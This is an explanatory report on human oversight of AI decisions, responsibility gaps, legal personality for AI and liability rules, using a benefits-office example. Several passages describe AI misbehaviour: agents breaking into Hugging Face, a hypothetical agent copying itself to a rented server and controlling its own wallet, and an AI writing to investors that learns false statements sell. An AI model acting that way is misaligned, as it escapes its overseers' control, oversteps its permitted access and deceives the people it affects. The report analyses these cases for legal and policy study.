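Regular use of AI may also weaken the skills reviewers need. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors who looked for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous, at four Polish centres. According to The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*, the centres introduced AI at the end of 2021. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before that date and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards.

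HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The link with AI also remained after the researchers allowed for patients' age and sex. But the study compared two periods and was not a randomised trial, so something else may have changed at the centres. It also covered only a few months of AI use. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a different study, by Okumura and colleagues, calls that study's longer-term results "a reassuring signal". The risk is plausible, but there is still only limited evidence for it.

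A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening gives the strongest evidence of successful supervision. It randomly assigned almost 106,000 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. AI also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to earlier analyses of the trial summarised in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*.

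The remaining cancers appeared between screenings. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, or about 82 and 93 women. Combined with the detection percentages, these rates imply that screening found roughly 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. So radiologists with AI found about 76 more cancers at screening, but only about 11 fewer appeared later. Some of the other additional cancers found with AI might otherwise have gone unnoticed until the next screening, or never caused harm. The trial is still a clear success, because screening with AI was no worse in terms of missed cancers that appeared later, and it took much less of the radiologists' time.

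The arrangement differed from the benefits office in several ways that probably mattered. According to Lund University, the AI gave each scan a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas. Because at least one radiologist still read every scan, they could examine the same evidence as the software and find something it had not marked, whereas the clerk had a score and an outdated record. The radiologists also already knew how to read scans without AI. The software shifted their attention towards the riskiest cases, while the benefits system sent the clerk more files.

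The trial had no group screened by AI alone. It shows that radiologists with AI can match or beat two radiologists, but not how many of the AI's mistakes the radiologists corrected. It is therefore better evidence for a well-designed division of labour than for people's ability to supervise machines.

### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer most needs information that the software did not use, such as the family's answer to a phone call. An AI agent's approval request should at least describe the effect of the action. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected the exact code changes were less likely to approve several risky types of action without close review. *Let the Agent Do It?* also recommends showing whether the user could undo the action.

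In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. This is weaker evidence that extra time helps than it seems, because part of the difference may be time spent repairing the defect after finding it. Giving everyone five more minutes might not have produced more discoveries, especially if they had used the time to rerun the same example. Time is still necessary, though it may not be sufficient, because a clerk with less than two minutes can't make the phone call.

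Asking people to make fewer decisions can give them more time for each one, though a crude reduction may not help. Yan let some participants set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. This cut the average number of requests from 18 to about 11, but these participants approved 67% of the out-of-scope actions they were asked about, a higher share than participants who reviewed everything. They had mostly set their rules to "ask", which postponed the decisions.

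The Swedish approach is more promising. If the benefits office used a simple test for conflicting or old records to pick out 150 of its 1,000 flags, the same four reviewers could spend ten minutes on each and still have three hours for spot checks on the rest. This works only if the test finds most of the wrong flags, and the spot checks would show whether it does.

People need more than a "reject" button to have authority over an automated system. In interviews after the Joint Research Centre experiment, professionals told Gaudeul and colleagues that they saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. A clerk whose manager counts suspensions will probably feel the same. The professionals also asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. With a rule such as "do not suspend payments on a record more than a month old", the clerk could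 refuse for a reason the manager had already accepted.

They also complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. Feedback may help considerably. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after the first three tasks, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51% in the next three. Every participant got this feedback, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Any effect may also fade. Participants fixed half of the hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The last figure comes from six people and could easily be due to chance. If the effect does fade, a clerk would need regular reminders of real mistakes rather than one training day a year.

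### From the laboratory to the office

Researchers usually planted the errors in these experiments, so they knew exactly how many the participants missed. A real office can't count missed errors this way. If a family doesn't appeal a wrongful suspension, the office counts it as correct in its statistics, and the clerk gets no feedback.

Errors are also much more common in most experiments than in a real system that people would tolerate. Participants who find a mistake in every third task have more reason to stay alert than a clerk who sees one wrong flag in a hundred, so laboratory results may be too optimistic. But volunteers may take less care than an official whose mistake could make a family homeless. It isn't clear which effect is larger. Short experiments also can't reproduce years of routine, staff shortages or pressure from a manager.

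Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the tasks and procedures researchers choose may not represent how people use AI in practice. Experiments on the accuracy of individual decisions would also not detect some benefits of having a human reviewer. A claimant may value a conversation with a person who can listen, even if the decision stays the same. An agency might buy a better system because it knows its staff will see the failures.

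Green proposed making agencies produce the evidence. Before adopting an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to justify using it, show that its human oversight works, and obtain public approval. The benefits office could, for example, randomly assign flags to two procedures, one with a phone call before suspension and one without, and follow the families for several months. A small office would struggle to do this alone. If one flag in a hundred is wrong, 1,000 flags contain only about ten mistakes, too few to show which procedure is better. Offices that use the same software would have to pool their results.

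## Whether autonomous systems leave nobody responsible

It would be unfair to blame the clerk in the benefits office for not noticing that the flag was wrong. The engineers may also have a good excuse if the software did something they could not have predicted. Some philosophers conclude that as machines act more independently, they will cause more and more harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed. The European Parliament once asked whether the machines should become legal persons.

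### The argument for a gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts with ordinary products. Users know from the manual or common knowledge how a product will behave, so people who use it normally are in control and answer for the results. Someone who burns down their house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

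A machine that keeps learning after its sale upsets this division. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Engineers can't simply remove such errors either, since a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some mistakes to improve.

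The general argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People are responsible only for what they can control and foresee.
2. Learning systems do things that nobody controls or foresees.
3. Someone ought to be responsible when those things cause harm.
4. So there is some harm that someone ought to be responsible for, but nobody is.

Matthias thought it unrealistic to give up such machines, and wanted a legal and moral way to deal with the gap. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, concluded instead that they should be given up in war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender, and asks whom a court should try.

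Sparrow thinks the programmers are not to blame if they warned the army that the weapon could choose the wrong targets. Even if they didn't, a weapon that learns can depart from their intentions, and he compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. Commanders who fire artillery accept the risk that it will land off target, but Sparrow thinks this comparison fails once a weapon really chooses its own targets. Damaging the machine or switching it off would count as punishment only if it could suffer in a way that people found morally compelling. An army would have to mourn such machines as it mourns soldiers, and so would lose a main reason for building them.

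Sparrow also argues that someone must be responsible because killing enemies without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin, and because their relatives are entitled to know who decided on the killing and why. He concludes that armies should not use weapons that make it impossible to hold anyone responsible.

### Owing money without deserving blame

Matthias usually treats moral responsibility and legal liability together, and much of his argument's force comes from this choice. It is plausible that people deserve blame only for what they could control and foresee, but much less plausible that they should pay compensation only for that. The law already makes blameless employers pay for their employees' mistakes. A legislature could likewise make the lift's manufacturer compensate the executive without implying that its engineers were to blame.

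Matthias himself observes that society spreads the cost of blameless accidents through taxes and insurance. Veluwenkamp describes a similar proposal by Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin, who hold the drivers of self-driving cars collectively responsible for accidents. This arguably justifies requiring all of them to pay a tax or buy insurance, even if no individual driver has done anything wrong.

Fault-based liability is closer to blame, and a gap can reappear under it. In its 2025 discussion paper, the Law Commission calls it a "liability gap" when no person or company is liable for what an AI system does. It gives the example of a household robot that injures an infant while cleaning. The robot had met every applicable standard and had never hurt anyone in an enormous number of tests. Nobody knows whether it misclassified the infant as rubbish or calculated that the home would stay cleaner if the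 infant could not make a mess.

The makers might argue that they could not have foreseen the child's injury. The Law Commission sees a difficulty with that defence, because English negligence law does not require anyone to foresee exactly how an injury will happen. A robot that moves around a home could obviously hurt a child somehow, even if the chance is tiny. But the makers could still win by showing that they took all reasonable precautions. The child would then get nothing from a negligence claim because nobody was at fault, even though the harm was foreseeable. Unpredictability, which worried Matthias most, would not be the main reason the claim failed.

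A gap in criminal law is harder to close. The Law Commission imagines a company that lets an AI system write to investors without anyone reading the messages. The system learns that false statements sell more investments. The relevant UK offence requires the company to have known that a statement was false or to have been reckless about it, and possibly neither applies here. It would be unfair to convict people of knowing something they did not know, but Parliament could create a different offence, as it did when it made companies criminally liable for failing to prevent bribery by people who work for them.

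### The decision to build and use a system

Nobody controls many of a learning system's individual outputs, but people have much more control over its general behaviour. The lift's manufacturer can't predict which executive will get stuck, but it can measure how often people wait too long and add a rule that sends a lift to anyone who has waited five minutes. Matthias sets the standard too high when he dismisses such statistical knowledge because it doesn't guarantee that a particular machine will work. If the benefits office knows that one flag in a hundred is wrong, it knows that it will stop some families' payments by mistake, even though it can't name them in advance.

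Matthias concedes that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings. He calls this a different point, but it may well be the main one for the person harmed.

Several philosophers have developed this reply. According to Veluwenkamp, Nyholm sees people as supervisors of autonomous systems and assigns responsibility using theories of how agents collaborate. On this view, a self-driving car works towards goals that people gave it, so it does not act alone. Johannes Himmelreich argues that commanders can control whether an autonomous weapon inflicts harm, and that being in command can be enough to make someone morally responsible.

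Sparrow's own comparison with child soldiers supports these critics. He argues that children are independent enough to escape their commanders' control but too immature to deserve full blame, so nobody is responsible when they kill. But most people would blame the commander who armed them, and international criminal law treats recruiting young children as a war crime. Using the children is worse because the commander can't control them.

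Sparrow could reply that recruiting a child is not the same wrong as killing the child's victims. This is a fair point, and it applies to AI too. Someone who deploys a badly tested system may be guilty of carelessness but not of anything as serious as the harm that follows. That person is then to blame, but less than the victims may think the harm deserves. And if the developer tested the system well and the user had good reason to rely on it, their decisions were not wrong, so nobody can be blamed for them.

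Two proposals try to make someone responsible even then. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens suggest that someone of high enough standing could give a "blank check", accepting responsibility for whatever a military robot does. This would give grieving relatives someone to question. It does less to make blame fair, because people can volunteer to explain or to pay, but volunteering doesn't make them guilty.

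Kiener (2025) argues that AI creates an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap, because people can owe an answer for harm without being at fault. In the benefits case, the clerk, the office and the software company might all owe the family an explanation. This would help the family somewhat, but each of the three could easily refer them to the other two.

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2020) denies that technology creates any responsibility gap, because he sees moral responsibility as a flexible practice that can adapt to new kinds of machine. People probably will adapt, but they may do it badly. An office could get used to blaming its clerks for the software's mistakes, which would leave no gap but would still be unfair.

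### Harm that is nobody's fault

It is also doubtful that someone must be responsible for every harm. Matthias himself gives the example of a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. When the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody blames the technician, and society accepts the loss. Matthias does not fully explain why treating a learning vehicle the same way would be intolerable.

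*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) describes Simpson and Müller's defence of this kind of tolerance. Bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being to blame, and people accept this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller would accept an AI system on similar terms if it reduced the overall risk, kept the risk to each individual as small as possible, and failed as rarely as the technology allows. The second condition rules out systems that make most people safer by putting a few in serious danger.

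Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in blame are acceptable but doubt that this test can identify them. People know roughly what reasonable care means for a bridge, but lawyers still disagree about what it means for AI. Their reply is convincing for now, but it will weaken as regulators and courts settle what developers and users must do.

Danaher (2022) goes further in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* and argues that some gaps are welcome. Some moral choices are tragic because every option sacrifices something important, as when a doctor has one ventilator and two dying patients. People can make such choices and live with the consequences, persuade themselves that nothing was lost, or pass the decision to someone else. Danaher thinks machines reduce the harm of passing the decision on, presumably because no other person has to bear the burden.

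This is a good reason to spare the doctor, provided that people have agreed on the rule the machine applies. It does not apply to the benefits office, which did not have to sacrifice one family to save another. A phone call would have prevented it from mistakenly stopping the family's payments. Danaher also focuses more on moral responsibility than on legal liability, as a review in Jotwell observes. A hospital could relieve its doctors of tragic choices and still compensate patients harmed by a defect in the machine.

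### Four gaps in place of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the debate wrongly treats responsibility as a single thing. They distinguish four responsibility gaps, and money would not fully close any of them.

| Gap | What is missing | How it could appear in the benefits office | What compensation would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who can fairly be blamed | The clerk, the managers and the engineers all have reasonable excuses | Pay the family's rent, but not identify a wrongdoer |
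| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their actions to each other | The clerk can't tell the family why the software flagged them | Nothing |
| Public accountability | Officials' ability to explain decisions to a public forum | The city council asks how the flags work, and the office refers it to a company that cites trade secrecy | Nothing |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and motivated to fulfil it | The engineers assume that checking old payroll records is the office's job | Help, if the expense makes someone take more care |

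Learning machines are only one cause of these gaps. Long before AI, large organisations could cause harm without a culprit because many people each contributed a small part. AI adds more contributors. An accident with an automated car might involve its driver, the manufacturer, two software companies, the agencies that regulate traffic and license drivers, and data from thousands of other drivers.

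Automation has also moved decisions out of public view. Caseworkers once had considerable discretion over individual claims, but much of it now belongs to the programmers and data analysts who design the system, often at private companies. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's research on welfare systems in some US states, where contractors could not or would not explain their software's failures. Software that follows fixed rules can cause this problem as easily as a neural network.

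They warn against "legal solutionism", the hope that new liability rules or a new legal status for machines will be enough. They propose designing systems for meaningful human control, using the tracking and tracing conditions. The warning is sound, but better explanations alone would not compensate people who are harmed.

### Making the AI system itself liable

In February 2017, the European Parliament asked whether robots' autonomy called for a new category of legal personality, usually known as electronic personhood. The Law Commission reports that experts in AI and other fields responded with an open letter calling legal personality for robots ethically and legally inappropriate. By October 2020, the Parliament had changed its position. In a resolution on civil liability for AI, it said legal personality was unnecessary because harm from AI nearly always results from someone building,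 deploying or interfering with a system.

Legal personality has never depended on being human or conscious, so a machine could have it. Companies have it, and so do temples in India and a river in New Zealand. The Law Commission describes legal personality as a bundle of rights and duties, and a legislature can choose which of these to grant. Similarly, Sparrow's argument that machines can't suffer does not rule out making them pay compensation, because courts routinely order companies to pay it and companies can't suffer either.

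The more serious problem is finding the money to compensate people. Suppose the fraud-detection system became a legal person and the software company gave it €50,000. If the system raised 1,000 flags a day, one in a hundred was wrong and each wrong suspension cost a family €5,000, one day's uncorrected errors would use up the whole sum. Families who sued over the second day's errors would win their cases but receive nothing.

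Compulsory insurance would be better for the families. On the same figures, the insurer would have to charge at least €50 per flag, plus its own costs. But the system has no income of its own, so the office or the software company would ultimately pay the premium. A legislature that can require insurance for the machine can instead require the office or the company to insure itself, without making the machine a legal person.

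Personality would also require a lot of administration. The Law Commission points out that English companies have to register, name their directors and the people who control them, and file accounts in return for limited liability. AI systems would probably need something similar. Courts would have to decide how careful an AI system should be, and comparing it with a reasonable human professional would be awkward if it was much better than people at some parts of a job and much worse at others. The legal person would also be hard to define, because a company can run thousands of copies of one model and replace them all overnight. A claimant would need to know which copy owned the €50,000.

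The Law Commission lists three possible advantages of legal personality for AI systems: it could fill liability gaps, encourage innovation by separating developers from liability, and give AI systems a reason to behave safely. The third would work only if engineers built the software to respond to the prospect of losing money, and they could instead build in a safeguard directly, such as a check for old payroll records.

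Separating developers from liability is also the main danger of giving AI systems legal personality. A software company could keep the fees from its fraud-detection system and leave the system to pay for its mistakes out of a small fund. The Law Commission calls this use of AI systems a "liability shield". Companies can already limit their losses by setting up subsidiaries, but a subsidiary has human directors with legal duties. An AI system without such directors would offer the same protection with fewer safeguards. The Law Commission made no recommendation, and said it was not clear that any existing system was advanced enough to justify legal personality.

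### Agents with no identifiable owner

The best argument for legal personality concerns AI agents that nobody appears to own. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, points out that when OpenAI's agents broke into the Hugging Face platform, California knew whom to sue because the agents belonged to OpenAI. Lopez, founder of the AI Rights Institute, then imagines an agent called Lucy. Someone starts Lucy in a laboratory or on a teenager's laptop and gives it web access, an email account and a cryptocurrency wallet. Lucy opens a second wallet that only it controls, copies itself to a rented server and keeps working. Nobody has documented such a case, but Lopez argues that existing technology would allow it.

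If Lucy damaged someone's business, the victim might have no human or company to sue. Making Lucy a legal person would at least give the victim a defendant, and perhaps one able to pay damages, since Lucy, unlike the fraud-detection system, might have assets of its own. This is a better argument for legal personality than any based on machines being hard to predict.

Even so, a judgment against Lucy would be worth little without access to the wallet. An agent that copies itself to another server to keep running may not obey a court order, and it could move its money faster than a court could find it. If the authorities did seize the wallet, they could use the money without calling Lucy a person. Maritime law already allows a court to have a ship arrested and sold to pay a claim, even if the owner never appears.

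Lucy also probably has an owner who is simply unknown, since somebody started the agent and gave it the means to act. In November 2026, the Linux Foundation launched the Agent Name Service project, which Lopez compares to the domain name system, which helps identify who runs a website. The service could help investigators trace agents to the people behind them, though someone who wanted to stay anonymous would presumably avoid registering.

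For untraceable agents, a compensation fund would probably work better than legal personality. In many countries, motor insurers already pay for a fund that compensates victims of hit-and-run drivers. AI companies could finance a similar fund for victims of unidentified agents. It could pay victims even if the agent's wallet was empty, which giving the agent legal personality would not make possible.

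Legal personality could make ownerless agents more common. If an agent became liable for itself once it had no owner, a company with a dangerous agent would have a reason to give up ownership of it. Any rule for such agents would have to keep the person or company that released them liable, however independent the agents later became.

### Whether the principle depends on a gap

The argument from Matthias and Sparrow holds in a narrower form than either intended. When careful people use a well-tested system for good reasons and it still injures someone, there may be nobody to blame. The same was already true of bridges, and it is a stronger reason to demand better tests than to ban the technology. Gaps in explanation are more common and more troubling, partly because they can occur in simple systems that designers could have made understandable.

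A gap in compensation is different because it depends on the law. The injured infant's family may lose in a country that requires proof of carelessness but win on the same facts in one that does not. Legislators can close this gap wherever they can identify a person or company able to pay, and cover most remaining cases with insurance or a fund.

The demand that a person or company bear liability therefore does not depend on whether a responsibility gap exists. It is straightforward to make someone pay when they are to blame. But the family has still lost its home if nobody is to blame, and the law must then either leave the loss with the family or move it to someone else. The lack of a culprit is no reason to leave it with the family, who had less influence over the system than anyone else involved.

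Dodig-Crnkovic (2026) argues in *Responsibility, Habit, and Control* that ultimate moral and legal responsibility must remain with people and institutions, even when autonomous systems supervise other autonomous systems. Legislatures can guarantee legal responsibility by naming who pays, but they can't guarantee moral responsibility in the same way, because passing a law does not make anyone morally guilty.

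## How fault, product and strict liability divide the cost of harm

Once a legislature has decided that somebody must pay for harm, it has to choose the rule that makes them pay. That choice affects how hard it is for people like the family in the benefits case to win, how much care companies take, and whether companies use a risky system at all.

### What an injured person has to prove

An injured person always has to show a loss and connect it to the defendant. The rest depends on the rule.

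| Rule | What the claimant must prove | What the family would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Fault-based liability | The defendant had a duty to take care, failed to do so, and thereby caused the loss | A careful software company would have tested the system on old payroll records, and the test would have prevented the suspension |
| Product liability | A product was defective, and the defect caused the loss | The software counts as a product, was defective, and led the office to stop the payments |
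| Strict liability for an activity | The rule covers the activity, and the activity caused the loss | The rule covers automated benefit checks, and the flag led the office to stop the payments |

Product liability would help the family less than the table suggests. It usually covers injury and damaged property, but this family lost income and a rented home. Many American courts also call a design defective only if a reasonable alternative would have been safer, which comes close to a test of whether the designers were careless.

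To prove fault, the family would have to name a precaution that somebody should have taken. The software company holds the test results and earlier complaints that might reveal one, and it may have updated the system since. A defendant can also dispute what it should have foreseen. OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to throw out a suit over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack.

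A long supply chain also makes causation harder to prove. In the benefits case, one agency sent an old payroll record, the software company matched it, another developer supplied the underlying model, and the office stopped the payments. Each can plausibly blame one of the others. Under strict liability, the person harmed does not have to prove carelessness but still has to prove causation.

### A barge in New York harbour

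The best-known test of carelessness comes from a dispute over a sunken barge. In January 1944, men from the tug Carroll readjusted the lines that held the barge Anna C to a Manhattan pier. The barge broke loose, hit a tanker's propeller and sank with its cargo of flour. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody noticed the leak because the barge's attendant had gone ashore the evening before.

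The court had to decide whether the barge's owner had been careless too. Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, compared the burden of adequate precautions (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). Omitting a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

Judge Learned Hand concluded that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours. The owner could therefore recover only two thirds of the cost of the sinking, one third from the tug's owner and one third from the company that had chartered the tug.

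Hand was thus using the formula to assess *contributory fault*, the injured party's own carelessness. Some older rules denied careless victims any compensation, but courts now more often reduce the amount. If the family in the benefits example had ignored several letters asking for a recent payslip, a court might have reduced their award.

The barge owner had to collect a separate share from each defendant. Under *joint and several liability*, a claimant can instead collect the whole sum from any one defendant, who must then seek contributions from the others. Suppose a court finds the benefits office 60% responsible for a €5,000 loss and the software company 40%, but the company is bankrupt. The family can collect the full €5,000 from the office under joint and several liability, but only €3,000 if each defendant owes just its own share. The joint rule helps people who cannot work out what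 happened inside a supply chain, though it can be harsh on the only solvent defendant.

### A careful firm can still do too much

Suppose a firm can earn €50,000 from a use of AI that carries a 10% chance of causing a €1 million loss to other people. The expected harm is €100,000. A €40,000 precaution would cut the chance to 2% and the expected harm to €20,000. Omitting it is careless under the Hand formula, because it costs half as much as the €80,000 of expected harm it would prevent. The cost should be compared with that €80,000 rather than the full €100,000, because some risk remains even with the precaution.

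| The firm's choice | Firm's expected result, fault-based liability | Firm's expected result, strict liability | Combined result for the firm and everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the AI without the precaution | −€50,000 | −€50,000 | −€50,000 |
| Use the AI with the precaution | +€10,000 | −€10,000 | −€10,000 |
| Do not use the AI | €0 | €0 | €0 |

The firm gains nothing by skipping the precaution under either fault-based or strict liability. But even when it takes the precaution, it keeps €10,000 while others bear an expected loss of €20,000. Under fault-based liability the firm goes ahead, because a careful firm owes nothing. Strict liability would also make it pay for the accidents that care does not prevent, so it would not go ahead.

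Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, explained this difference in terms of activity levels. Drivers who are liable only for careless driving will drive carefully but too much, since they can ignore the danger that each extra mile poses to pedestrians. Strict liability gives them a reason to consider how much they drive as well as how carefully. Taxi fares will then rise to cover the cost of expected accidents, and passengers will take fewer trips. A software company that had to pay for wrongful suspensions would similarly charge more for its fraud-detection system, and some offices might decide they did not need it.

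Strict liability has the opposite weakness when victims can also reduce the danger. Pedestrians who know that drivers are liable even when they drive carefully will take care, so as not to lose their compensation, but may walk too much. Shavell proved that no rule based on the two sides' care and the harm done can give both the right incentives, and described choosing a rule as choosing the lesser of two evils. The choice seems fairly easy for the benefits system, because the family cannot sensibly claim fewer benefits to avoid being wrongly flagged, whereas the office can decide how many people to score. The choice is harder when a business connects an experimental AI agent to its own customer database, because the business can limit its own exposure.

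The effect of a liability rule also depends on what customers know. Buyers who understand the risks perfectly will pay less for a dangerous product, which gives the seller a reason to make it safer whatever the liability rule. But few people who ask a chatbot for medical advice can judge how often it is wrong.

Courts can weaken both rules by requiring proof that the defendant probably caused the harm. In the example, the precaution would prevent eight out of ten accidents, so a victim of a careless firm can show that it would probably have prevented theirs. If the only available precaution instead cost €30,000 and cut the chance of an accident from 10% to 6%, it would prevent €40,000 of expected harm, so omitting it would still be careless. But it would prevent only four accidents in ten, and a court that requires a probability above 50% would reject every claim based on its absence. The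 firm could then omit the precaution without owing damages. *Causation and Foreseeability*, a survey of the economic literature, discusses proportional liability as an alternative to this threshold. Under that rule, the careless firm would pay each victim 40% of the loss. Strict liability avoids this difficulty because the victim needs to show only that the AI caused the loss, not that the precaution would have prevented it.

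### Is advanced AI like dynamite?

American courts already impose strict liability for activities they consider abnormally dangerous. The activity must be uncommon and must create a highly significant risk even when everyone takes reasonable care, according to Shavell (2018) in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*. Blasting is the standard example. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives a neighbour's pet tiger as another example and argues that developing frontier AI, the most capable models, belongs in much the same category.

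In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) bases a similar argument on computer security. Models are getting better at breaking into systems, and their guardrails will always be imperfect, so some danger remains however careful a company is. Under strict liability, judges and juries would not have to interpret new research to decide what counts as reasonable care. Porcaro suggests that a company that hosts a model and the person who uses it might be jointly and severally liable.

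The point about courts is persuasive, and Shavell supports it with the example of a construction firm that may know it should replace an old crane. If an injured person could not prove this, negligence law gives the firm little reason to buy a new one. AI developers probably know about many precautions that no outsider could identify. Porcaro's main example, the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, is less helpful because, by Porcaro's account, OpenAI tested the model with few safeguards. That sounds like ordinary carelessness rather than a danger that remains despite care.

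There are also two legal obstacles. Porcaro acknowledges that courts have traditionally looked for a risk of physical harm, whereas a break-in may cause only financial loss or expose data. The requirement that the activity be uncommon could be just as hard to meet. Only a few companies train frontier models, but Shavell notes that one company's activity can count as common if it is "pervasive within the community", as a gas network is. A court could easily find that a popular chatbot is pervasive too.

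Shavell would abolish this requirement, which exempts dangerous activities such as driving and hunting just because many people do them. No other country appears to use it. In Germany, though, imposing strict liability is almost entirely up to the legislature, so supporters there would have to persuade lawmakers instead of judges. Any such rule would also have to define which AI it covers. A rule covering only frontier models would not help the family, whose trouble came from a simple mismatch with an old record.

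### Why keep a fault-based rule?

Shavell is unpersuaded by the standard objection that strict liability discourages useful activities, and the objection fails in the example above because the AI does more harm than good. But if the same use of AI also provides €30,000 of benefits to people who pay nothing for it, such as researchers who learn from the results, its net benefit with the precaution is €20,000. The firm still expects to lose €10,000 under strict liability, so it stops using the AI. Fault-based liability gives the better result in this case. A government could instead keep strict liability and subsidize the firm, but it would have to identify those benefits and fund the subsidy.

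Negligence cases can also show other developers which precautions they need, when the court explains why a developer was careless. But a strict liability judgment may establish only that the system caused the loss.

A *safe harbour* protects a firm from some or all claims if it follows a specified standard. This would give firms more certainty than either rule, which is attractive while nobody knows what a court will regard as reasonable care for a new kind of AI. If the standard in the example required the €40,000 precaution, the firm would take it, go ahead and owe nothing for the remaining accidents. But if a further €5,000 would cut the chance of an accident from 2% to 1%, the firm would have no financial reason to spend it, even though it would prevent €10,000 of expected harm. A standard for AI could become outdated in this way within months. A milder version would treat compliance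 as evidence of care but let the injured person argue that the firm should have done more.

A regulator can require a precaution or forbid an activity before anyone is hurt, without relying on victims to find out what happened and sue. But it needs to know which precautions are worthwhile, and companies usually know much more about their own systems than regulators do. Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability deals directly with the main policy problem of frontier AI. Weil is replying to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see liability mostly as a way to fill gaps until regulators impose meaningful rules.

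The two approaches are compatible and work best against different harms. Strict liability suits frequent, moderate losses that have a clear cause and that a company can pay for. It is much less suitable for rare disasters.

### When the loss is larger than the firm

Liability deters a firm only up to the amount it can pay. Shavell's survey *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* calls this the judgment-proof problem. If the firm in the example has only €200,000 available for damages, it expects to pay €20,000 without the precaution, not €100,000. It would keep €30,000 by skipping the precaution and at most €10,000 by taking it, so under either rule it goes ahead without the precaution.

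Strict liability can even lead to less care than fault-based liability here. Suppose the firm can pay up to €450,000. Under fault-based liability, the precaution removes an expected payment of €45,000, so it is worth its €40,000 cost. Under strict liability, the precaution only reduces the expected payment from €45,000 to €9,000, a saving of €36,000, so the firm skips it and uses the AI anyway. In this example, this happens only within a narrow range of assets.

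Compulsory insurance can solve much of the problem. An insurer that covered the full €1 million under strict liability would have to charge at least €100,000 without the precaution and €20,000 with it. The firm could not make a profit either way, so it would stop. But the insurer must be able to check whether the firm took the precaution. If it charged careful and careless firms the same premium, insurance would weaken the incentive to take care. Insurers would also struggle to price a kind of accident that had never happened.

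Some AI risks could cause losses too large for any insurer to cover. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large to compensate. Weil proposes a form of punitive damages, which exceed the claimant's actual loss, to make developers pay for some of that risk before a catastrophe happens. For example, if experts expected one €100 billion catastrophe for every 1,000 similar but smaller accidents, courts could add €100 million to the award for each smaller accident.

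The logic is sound, but the sum depends almost entirely on the estimate. If there were really one catastrophe per 10,000 accidents, the developer would pay ten times too much. If the catastrophe came before any smaller accident, the developer would have paid nothing in advance. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of the proposal, acknowledges that current American law falls short, partly because it requires provable negligence. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) describes Weil's broader plan, which combines strict liability and punitive damages with insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities. Such a requirement is itself regulation in advance, since someone must measure the capabilities before the developer can know how much cover to buy.

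### Is a chatbot's output a product or speech?

Product liability applies only to products, and it is unclear whether a conversation with a chatbot counts as one. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, but American courts have not settled the question, and constitutional protection of free speech complicates it.

The best-known case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company after her teenage son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide, alleging that its chatbot had encouraged him. According to Quimbee's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, the defendants argued that the First Amendment protected what the chatbot wrote and, failing that, that product liability did not apply because the app was a service. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let the case proceed, rejecting the free-speech defence "at least for now", according to The Star's *In lawsuit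 over teen's death, US judge rejects arguments* (2025).

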